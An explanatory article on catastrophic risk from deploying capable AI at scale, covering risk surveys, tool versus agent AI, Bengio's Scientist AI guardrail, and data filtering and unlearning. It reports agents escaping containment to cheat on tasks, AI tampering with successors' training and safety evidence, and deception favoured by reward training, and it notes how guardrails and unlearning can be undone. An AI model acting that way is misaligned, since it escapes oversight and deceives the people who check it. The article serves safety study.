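# Can capable AI be deployed at scale without catastrophic risk?

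## What counts as catastrophe, and what deployment at scale means

The central safety question about large-scale AI deployment is whether a society can run very capable AI systems in huge numbers, and gain the benefits in medicine, science and ordinary work, without a serious chance of mass death, lasting loss of human control or the collapse of institutions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, already reports more than a billion users. A growing share of the software built on such systems also acts on the world directly, by editing files, sending email and moving money.

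### The basic terms

Training produces a model, which is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers turn an input, such as text, into an output. Each running instance of the file is a copy. Millions of copies of one model can run at once on different tasks, all with the same strengths and flaws. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a code runner or a bank account. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft.

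Deployment can be internal, public or open-weight. In internal deployment, only the developer's staff and systems use the model, often to help build the next one. In public deployment, customers use the model through an app or API while the weights stay on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse and switch the model off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded.

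A model can be dangerous even if it is kept in-house. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the voluntary rulebook of the company that makes the Claude models, separated the risks of using a powerful model from the risks of merely having one, such as theft of the weights or the model escaping during internal use. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), extends the company's published risk reports to models it uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

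### How large a catastrophe is

The 2023 policy put the scale of catastrophic harm at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses nearly the same figures for "severe harm", though it counts grave injuries along with deaths. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps that document as its foundation. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on this scale or worse.

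Anthropic applied the figures only to harm that the model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it. The second condition limits them to marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what would exist anyway. In a footnote, Anthropic described broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part as important but out of scope. This is a large exclusion because it leaves out gradual shifts of power altogether. The 2026 version replaces the figures with "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is a higher and vaguer threshold.

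Civilisational risk is the narrower category of harm from which humanity might not recover, through extinction or through permanent loss of control over its own future. Extinction differs from smaller disasters in more than the number of deaths. After a disaster that kills thousands, the survivors investigate, compensate victims and rewrite the rules, and a good deal of safety engineering began with inquiries of that kind. Extinction would leave nobody to do this. A recoverable disaster with a 1% chance each year happens about once a century, and a society can plan for it. An unrecoverable disaster with the same yearly chance has a 63% chance of happening within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and no number of safe years beforehand would make up for it. Extinction also removes everyone who would have lived later, though philosophers disagree about how much that should count.

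### Four routes from a capable system to catastrophe

The most familiar route is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes a case from September 2026, in which Anthropic said its systems had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The same research could lead to better vaccines, so the request alone does not show whether the person intended harm.

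In misalignment, the danger comes from the AI itself, which pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy describes how AI systems that do much of the work inside an AI company could tamper with the training of their successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

AI agents can cause harm without anyone intending it. Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that deployed agents have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. These accidents were local. To become catastrophic, a mistake has to be repeated, which can easily happen because many agents run on the same few models. One faulty update could cause the same error across banks or power grids on the same day, which is called a correlated failure. Stein adds that such structural harms remain mostly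 theoretical.

The last route is a slow change in who holds power, without any attack or malfunction. Strikes give workers leverage because employers need their labour, and rulers bargain with the public partly because they need its labour and consent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that these checks on power may weaken as AI takes over people's work. For example, employers would have less reason to give in to a strike if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

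Some specialists find the more extreme scenarios unconvincing. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council, told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that the arguments "don't really hold water" and help the laboratories to recruit. The same article reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if AI entered the chain of decision. RAND's finding depends on how people have built the command systems rather than on how dangerous the model is, so it is reassuring only as long as those systems stay unchanged.

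### How far deployment has already gone

In December 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February the company had reported 900 million weekly users and more than nine million paying business users. By July it counted over two million businesses among those its models reach, CTV News reported. These are the company's own counts and probably run somewhat high. OpenAI concedes in a study cited by Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can lead to double counting.

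The volume of work AI does may be a better measure of scale than the number of users. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI was processing more than 15 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute through its programming interfaces. That is over 21 trillion a day from one company, excluding ChatGPT itself.

None of this shows how much of the AI in use can act. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied that question by looking at the tools available to agents. Most large developers support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software, and programmers publish the connecting programs, called servers, in public repositories. Stein collected 19,388 of these servers, dating from November 2024 to February 2026, which offered 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools into those that only read data, those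 that help an agent reason and those that change something outside it. Human checkers agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

Action tools, the ones that change something, made up 36% of all tools. Weighted by downloads, their share rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a whole browser or computer, drove the increase. They were 14% of the tools but 45% of the downloads. Software work accounts for about 90% of downloads. Most action tools serve tasks of moderate consequence, such as editing files, but financial transactions are a fast-growing exception. Agents also increasingly help build the tools that agents use. AI assistance left visible traces in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026.

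However, downloads only count installations, and these data don't show how often agents then used the tools, or for what. Download figures existed for only about a fifth of the servers, and they overrepresent developers trying things out. The most reliable finding is the direction of change. Early in the period, most downloads were of tools that let agents look things up, and by the end most were of tools that let agents take actions.

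### How experts rank the risks

In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues put 24 kinds of AI risk to 272 specialists in a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which the participants see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The specialists spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, for the years 2025 to 2030. They did this once on the assumption that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific measures, and once on the assumption that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

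| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI as a weapon, and it overlaps with "dangerous capabilities", which covers the abilities themselves and the harm they can do through misuse, misalignment or accident. Five averages lie within 0.05 of each other, so their order means little. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe instead would put misalignment, at about 17%, ahead of false information. The order was different again when the specialists were asked for their top three concerns across all 24 risks,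 with 26.8% naming weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 22.1% disinformation.

The percentages look alarming but need careful handling, because Saeri and colleagues count any of three outcomes as a catastrophe: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. An attack that killed 50,000 people would be a catastrophe by Anthropic's 2023 figures but would fall below the Delphi threshold for deaths. The financial threshold is far lower than the one for deaths. At $10 million a life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A participant thinking of a market crash could therefore answer 20% while considering mass death very unlikely. Forecasting tournaments that asked about much larger death tolls, such as 800 million, got answers between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

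Readers can't add the 24 figures together, because the same event could count under several headings. The study's large and varied panel thinks ordinary precautions would help a great deal but would still leave each of the 24 risks with at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years.

### Three questions and a formula

The question of whether deployment at scale can be safe has three parts. The first is whether developers can separate what makes a model useful from what makes it dangerous. The second is what changes when millions of copies of a model work at the same time, sometimes with each other. The third is where the line lies between acceptable and unacceptable systems. People can draw that line with stated limits on risk or with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

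Each of these has an engineering answer and a political one, and the two can differ. A safe arrangement may be possible in principle but unlikely while companies and states race each other. Anthropic acknowledges this in its 2026 policy, which separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry needs, and does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. It reasons that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. But every developer can reason this way, and then nobody pauses. Saeri and colleagues call this a collective-action problem, because the developer that slows down bears the whole burden while society at large gets the benefit. Their panel put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics about ten percentage points lower if governments and organisations make an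 effort to address it, one of the largest drops in the study. The drop may mean the specialists think the problem is tractable, but it may also reflect measures already under way or a high starting estimate with more room to fall. The study's design makes it impossible to tell which explanation is right.

A simple product helps to keep the pieces apart:

> risk = exposure × chance of failure × chance that it is not stopped × severity

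Exposure is the number of chances for something to go wrong. If agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and one in a million goes harmfully wrong, there are 100 failures a day. If people and software catch 99 of them and the one they miss costs $50,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. Ten times as many tasks means ten times the loss, unless the failure rate, the share of failures missed or the cost per failure falls tenfold.

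The third factor is the easiest to overlook. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons concerns only that factor. So does a survey finding, cited by Stein, that 68% of those who deploy agents typically allow them no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. Longer tasks are worth more money, so deployers have a commercial incentive to relax that limit.

The formula misleads when a single loss could be enormous and when its factors are correlated. One enormous loss can have the same average as 365 small ones, and for extinction, no value for the last factor makes the product meaningful. An agent that conceals its errors is more likely to fail and less likely to be caught, and a flaw that all copies share can cause a year's worth of failures in an hour when checkers expected four.

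Severity depends heavily on what the system can reach. Stein observes that the underlying model determines how far an agent tends towards bad behaviour, while its tools determine whether that tendency becomes a harmful act. This suggests limiting severity by taking away the model's means of acting while leaving its knowledge intact.

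## AI that answers questions but does not act

Developers could build AI that only answers questions and leave every action to people. Supporters of this proposal think the gravest dangers come from agency, the capacity to pursue goals by acting on the world, and that AI can be intelligent without it. Such a system could pick out a promising drug from a million candidates, but doctors would decide whether to run a trial.

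### Tool AI and AI services

Holden Karnofsky (2012) argued for what he called "tool" AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was then co-head of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which hoped to make superintelligent AI safe by giving it exactly the right goal. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the goal was safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that nobody could test this one before the world's fate depended on it.

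Karnofsky's model for a safer system was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. A tool uses a fixed body of data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure, then shows the result and the reasons for it. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Since only the last step differs, he expected that programmers could build most kinds of advanced AI as tools by leaving out the instruction to execute. A tool would also have no motive to mislead its users, though it could still misinterpret a question.

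The engineer K. Eric Drexler described a possible economy of such systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of one general agent. To design a bridge, one service might draft options, another might check them for faults, and an engineer would choose among them. Each service stops when it has delivered its product, so none needs a long-term plan. Drexler argued that AI research could also speed up a great deal if separate services automated its steps, without any single system rewriting itself.

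Drexler did not claim that agents were impossible or harmless, and he has since written that the importance of worries about agents "is assumed, not debated". *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, an online comment that quotes this line, argues that anyone who can build well-behaved advanced AI could probably use the same methods to build badly behaved agents.

Karnofsky's argument is partly outdated because he pictured the scoring and display steps as separate pieces of code, whereas developers now train a single network to produce the answer directly. They first train it to continue human writing, then reward it for answers that people approve of. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that training a network to imitate people can give it human drives such as self-preservation, and that training it for reward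 can favour deception. If they are right, a chatbot with no tools may already have goals of a sort, and withholding the power to act would not make it a tool without goals, like Google Maps.

### How Scientist AI works

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, has become the main advocate of AI without agency. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. These incidents make the need for AI without agency look more pressing. He and his colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which they want to train to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people.

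In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Their Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, drops the goal-directedness and limits the affordances to reporting probabilities. They restrict both because agency comes in degrees and either restriction could be imperfect.

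The system has two main components. One, the world model, generates theories that would explain the data, written as statements about cause and effect. It weights each theory by Bayes' rule, multiplying the theory's prior probability by the probability of the observed data if the theory were true. Shorter theories get higher priors, with each extra bit of description halving the prior probability. A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable (2¹⁰ = 1,024). To become equally probable, it must assign the observed data a probability about a thousand times higher than its rival does.

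The other component, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. Ideally it would average the predictions of all the theories according to their weights. No computer can go through every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, partly by training on artificial examples generated from the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on one page of code but which takes a large network to play well. They conceded in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, and that nobody had yet shown how to scale them up.

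Averaging over theories matters for safety because two theories can fit the data equally well but give different answers about whether an action is harmful. A network trained in the ordinary way can settle on either one, so it may report with near certainty that the action is safe. A system that averages over both reports about a 50% chance of harm. It also averages over plausible readings of its instructions, so an action can fail the check even if it is dangerous under only one reading of a safety rule.

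*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a more mathematical version of the design and adds two rules. The first is that only direct measurements, executed computations and proofs count as facts in the training data. If a company's report says that its dam is safe, the data record only that the company wrote this on a certain date. The system treats the dam's safety as unknown and estimates its probability from everything else it has learned.

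The other rule, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that training never rewards the system for what happens after people read its answers. Training a chatbot on its users' approval breaks this rule. So does keeping whichever version of a forecaster proves most accurate after release, because a forecaster could improve its accuracy by making the world easier to predict.

### A proposed action, scored and refused

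Bengio and his colleagues expect that companies may build agents regardless, so they also offer Scientist AI as a guardrail, a system that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks the risky ones. Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's computers proposes to delete an old folder to free up space. The guardrail weighs three theories about the folder, with invented numbers:

| Theory | Weight | Chance that deletion harms patients | Contribution to the total |
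|---|---|---|---|
| The folder holds only outdated copies | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| A working system still reads some of the files | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| The folder holds the only copy of some patient records | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

The total is about 12%. If the hospital has set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion, and the agent has to find another way or ask a person. A system that used only the most likely theory would have estimated 0.1% and allowed the deletion.

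The network only approximates the true average, so the 2025 design also calls for an error range around each probability and a stricter limit where the range is wide. For example, an estimate of 0.8% would fail a 1% limit if the true value could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%.

The 2026 version measures how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, multiplies the odds of harm. This makes it strict about rare disasters and lenient about risks that are already high. Raising the chance of a disaster from one in a billion to one in a million multiplies the odds by a thousand, while raising the chance of some other harm from 20% to 30% multiplies them by only 1.7. A tenfold limit would block the first increase and allow the second, even though the second adds far more expected harm if the two harms are equally severe. The mathematics does not determine the right limit, so operators would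 need to choose one for each kind of harm.

Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could easily get round it. Suppliers of guardrails for the most advanced agents therefore have to keep pace with the companies that build those agents.

### What LawZero has built and measured

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and that its managers had not yet decided what the final product would be. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027,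 starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini.

So far, the case for Scientist AI rests almost entirely on theory. The 2026 paper sets out what relabelling the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The one experiment described in LawZero's list of papers tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This may help to show whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it is not evidence of how well Scientist AI would work.

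The main theoretical result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place. The limit is the product of two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among predictors that score equally well in training, before training favours any of them. The other is the factor by which training might raise that share by accident. If the share is one in a billion and training can raise it at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million.

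Those figures are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small, because a serious disaster would take many false reassurances that fit together, and training does not reward producing them. It is harder to be confident about the second quantity. Training methods tend to find some solutions, such as simpler ones, more readily than others that fit the data just as well. If a predictor with a hidden planner were one of the easily found solutions, the factor could be very large. The theorem assumes a bound on the factor but does not prove it, so experiments would have to show that the bound holds.

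The guardrail planned for 2027 may lack even this support, because the theorem is about a predictor trained from scratch on relabelled data. The short-term plan in the 2025 paper was to adapt an existing leading model, which would keep the imitated human traits that the new design is meant to avoid. The paper acknowledges that such early steps give weaker assurances.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

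A forecast can alter events even if the system that makes it has no goals. Suppose depositors trust an AI's published forecasts about a bank. If the AI puts the chance of collapse at 5%, they stay calm and the bank survives. If it puts the chance at 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. Either forecast would turn out to be right, so training for accuracy doesn't determine which one the AI publishes. This problem is inherent in the design and would remain even if every developer were careful and every user honest.

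In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the system about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no influence. That removes the incentive to steer events, but a bank regulator wants a forecast for the real world, where depositors will read it. The 2026 version of the proposal instead treats publishing a forecast as an event whose effects the system can estimate. Ordinary program code, which people can inspect, then picks a forecast that would come true if published.

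Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once people respond to it. If drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam above 50%, and crowd onto it otherwise, every forecast will be wrong. The code then looks for the forecast with the smallest error.

This is an improvement, since auditors can read a rule in program code but not a preference in a neural network. Someone still has to write the rule. This is easy for the bank, where the system should publish the forecast under which the bank survives. If two forecasts would each help a different candidate win an election, no neutral rule exists for choosing between them, and the 2025 paper proposes that the system withhold the answer.

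A strong predictor also has to model itself, because it is part of the world it predicts. Critics fear that a hidden planner could form inside the network and bias its answers. Scientist AI is meant to expose such a planner by listing the statements behind each prediction and giving each statement a probability that affects the result. The planner would then have to appear in those statements or distort many predictions at once, and training penalises such distortion. Bengio and colleagues admit that this method covers only the knowledge a network can put into words.

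### From predictor to agent in a few lines of code

Scientist AI's designers describe an easy way to turn it into an agent. A user writes a short program that asks the predictor what an agent with a certain goal would do next. The program carries out the answer, which is the step Karnofsky left out, then adds the result to the next question and repeats. The combined system has a goal, a memory and a way to act, even though the predictor itself never has a goal.

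*Tools want to become agents* describes asking a planning tool for the best plan that uses only the resources its owner controls. The AI is one of those resources, and probably the most useful, so the tool may recommend that its owner run it as an agent. Karnofsky would answer that people can read the plan before anyone follows it. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is less confident that readers would catch the problem, because a summary can leave out the drawback they would have cared about, and people check a tool less as they come to trust it.

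In reply, Bengio and his colleagues propose applying the guardrail to Scientist AI's own answers, so that it would refuse the dangerous steps of such a loop. This can work while the developer runs the system, but someone with a copy of the weights can delete the check. The 2026 safety argument does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction. Even a predictor that nobody turns into an agent may help other agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that good planners without goals of their own will speed things up once there are agents that can use them.

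An AI designed only to answer questions can easily be turned into one that acts. How often people do this depends on what they gain, and they gain more when the AI is a better predictor.

### Why agents earn more

People mostly want results more than advice on how to get them. Gwern argues that agents will therefore beat tools in any competitive market, because a person who approves each step slows the work down. If an unsupervised agent does an hour of human work in one minute, it is sixty times faster than a person. If someone then spends ten minutes checking the result, the process takes eleven minutes and is only about five and a half times faster. A faster agent would barely help, so the obvious way to save time is to drop the check.

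The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern reports, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Gwern makes the more ambitious claim that agents will also be more intelligent, even at answering questions, because they can choose what to learn from, how long to compute and what to look up. In principle, an agent that is free to do nothing never has to do worse than a tool. However, many of Gwern's examples stretch the meaning of agency because they take place inside the computation, such as concentrating on one part of an input. Scientist AI could do that too, and its designers already plan to let it spend extra time on hard questions. Experiments do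 require contact with the world, so Bengio and colleagues would let the system design them and have people run them. That is slower, so the objection about cost still applies.

The case for agents on cost is strong, and later evidence, such as the shift towards action tools in Stein's download data, has mostly supported it. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says laboratories build agents because their users want them.

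This objection is about incentives, so a better predictor does not answer it. Two replies to it rely on governments to take the decisive step. Karnofsky argued that a programmer who would rush to release an agent to gain power would also ignore any safety theory, so the remedy is security that stops such people. Bengio and his colleagues hope that countries will agree more easily on limits for agents if a safer system already provides many of the benefits.

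Competition could also make Scientist AI less safe. Customers will tend to buy the versions whose answers they like, and a company that keeps those versions and drops the others is selecting for effects on people, which violates consequence invariance. A publicly funded non-profit can probably follow this rule more easily than a company with competitors.

### Catastrophe without an agent

A system with no goals can still tell someone how to make a virus spread more easily. The user supplies the goal and the means of acting, and the AI supplies the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and list bioweapons, explosives and propaganda tailored to sway elections among the possible misuses. The 2026 safety argument does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. A wrong answer about a drug's safety could do great harm if enough doctors relied on it, even if the system had no goals.

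To address misuse, the designers propose that the guardrail score questions and answers as well as actions, and withhold anything too dangerous. But the probability of harm can depend on who is asking, as with the chikungunya proposal that Anthropic's systems blocked, and the guardrail may not know who that is.

A user could also split a dangerous project into many questions that each look harmless. The 2026 predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a hidden planner to pursue a long scheme but also prevents the predictor from detecting a pattern across a user's questions. The surrounding code could feed the user's earlier questions back in, but this would restore some of the memory that the design leaves out.

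Bengio and his colleagues say that technical measures alone will not prevent misuse, and they also call for laws and international treaties. Restricting who may use a model and keeping the most dangerous knowledge out of it would both reduce the danger, whether or not the model is an agent.

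## Narrow AI and the removal of dangerous knowledge

Scientist AI would remove a model's goals but keep its knowledge. Developers can also limit what a model can do, either by building it for a single task or by keeping certain knowledge out of an otherwise general model. Users cannot extract knowledge that a model never learned, so these limits could also help against misuse, which removing goals does not prevent.

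### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues for narrow AI systems. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. He describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). According to the essay's executive summary, a system with all three at or above the level of the best humans could replace people wholesale, and a superhuman one would be impossible to control. Aguirre wants governments to prevent that combination and to regulate other systems in proportion to their risk.

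The three properties are much less dangerous separately than together. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, can plan better than any human within the game but has no concept of anything outside it, including the people who could switch it off. A system with all three properties could recognise those people as an obstacle, work out a way round them and act on it.

A later chapter, Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, gives a bidding bot, a small language model and AlphaGo as examples of the least worrying systems. The other rows of this table follow from Aguirre's definitions:

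| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low outside the game | Low | Superhuman at Go |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None | Low | Superhuman at one task |
| Chatbot built on a leading model | Low | High | High |
| Coding agent built on a leading model | High | Fairly high | High |

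A chatbot and a coding agent can run on the same model, so low autonomy gives little lasting protection once a model is general and intelligent.

The scheme is also better suited to addressing loss of control than misuse. A narrow model that designed poisons would have the same ratings as AlphaFold. Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous, but compares them to a chainsaw and uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger.

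### What narrow systems can deliver

AlphaFold was possible because biologists had spent decades working out protein shapes by experiment and storing them in a public archive. Narrow AI does well when it has plenty of examples and a clear measure of success, as it also does in speech recognition and weather forecasting. Aguirre argues that tools of this kind could bring almost everything people want from AI, because the world already has millions of talented people who could use them. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost".

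Other work has no archive of right answers or draws on too many fields. To find out why a drug trial failed, someone may have to read the protocol, question the chemistry, go through doctors' notes and rerun the statistics. Much office work is like this, and so is writing software from a customer's vague description. Aguirre suggests joining AI components and ordinary software into larger systems that people can monitor. The whole system would be general and capable, but no single part would come close to being both. However, something still has to decide which part to use next, and the work slows down if that is a person, while a general model in that role brings the system close to the combination Aguirre wants to prevent.

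He says such tools are probably manageable as long as they stay about as powerful as the best systems when he was writing. The leading models have since moved well past that level.

### Filtering before training

Developers can try to keep a general model ignorant of one subject by removing the relevant documents from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons. A language model first drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Software then searched every training document for those terms, and about 92% contained too few to need a closer look. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model trained on nearly 200,000 examples to tell risky biology from other text. The classifier scored each document, and the filter discarded those above a cut-off. The researchers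 then trained new models from scratch on the remaining documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

A lower cut-off would miss fewer hazardous documents but discard more harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. In a collection of a million documents, 10,000 of them hazardous, the classifier would catch 9,800 of the hazardous documents, miss 200 and discard about 12,500 harmless ones.

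It is also hard to predict how well a filter will work. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six methods of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One scored best on AI-written test documents. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained without filtering.

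The best filter lowered the score on those questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing. That margin was small to begin with, so the result is fairly weak evidence about models with a lot of knowledge.

Outsiders can't tell how widely companies use such filters. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models.

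### Unlearning after training

Filtering the training data can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Researchers can instead try to remove it afterwards, which is called unlearning and takes far less computation than retraining. In a method called circuit breaking, they collect text on the subject they want to remove and text on subjects they want to keep. They then adjust the model so that the unwanted text produces scrambled activity inside the network, while the other text produces the same activity as before.

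After unlearning, a model can do as badly on a test as one trained on filtered data, but much of the knowledge remains in its parameters, and further training can bring it back. Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from small models in several ways and measured how much retraining it took to restore it. It took 13 million tokens of biology text after a leading unlearning method and 92 million after strict filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that even retraining on harmless text could undo circuit breaking, so a company that adapts a model to its own business might remove a safeguard without meaning to.

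### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers made two stricter versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

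When the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, though circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly more than filtering did. The researchers saw no overall loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is not a large amount in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training text. The test questions and accompanying documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous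 material might be harder to assemble, which would deter an amateur more than a government.

The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping this would make a model harder to retrain than one that merely lacked the information. It had no clear benefit, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

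### Hiding words and building compartments

More recent methods try to remove less of the harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. If a history of a city contains one sentence about surgery, this method can keep the model from learning that sentence while still training it on the rest. The models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

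The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. It predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When the researchers filtered whole documents instead, the figure was only one thirtieth. They could still teach the filtered model to refuse medical questions, although some earlier studies had suggested that a model must know about a danger to decline to help with it.

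Filters always miss something, and Shilov and colleagues looked for a way to make the misses less harmful. They reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Documents labelled as containing that subject changed only the reserved part, which they set to zero after training. Documents that the labelling had missed also changed mainly the reserved part, because the network had already begun to handle the subject there. In one test, they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The rest of the network learned only about as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from one million.

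They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. It lost more biology than filtered models with the same general knowledge, but training took about 5% more computing power.

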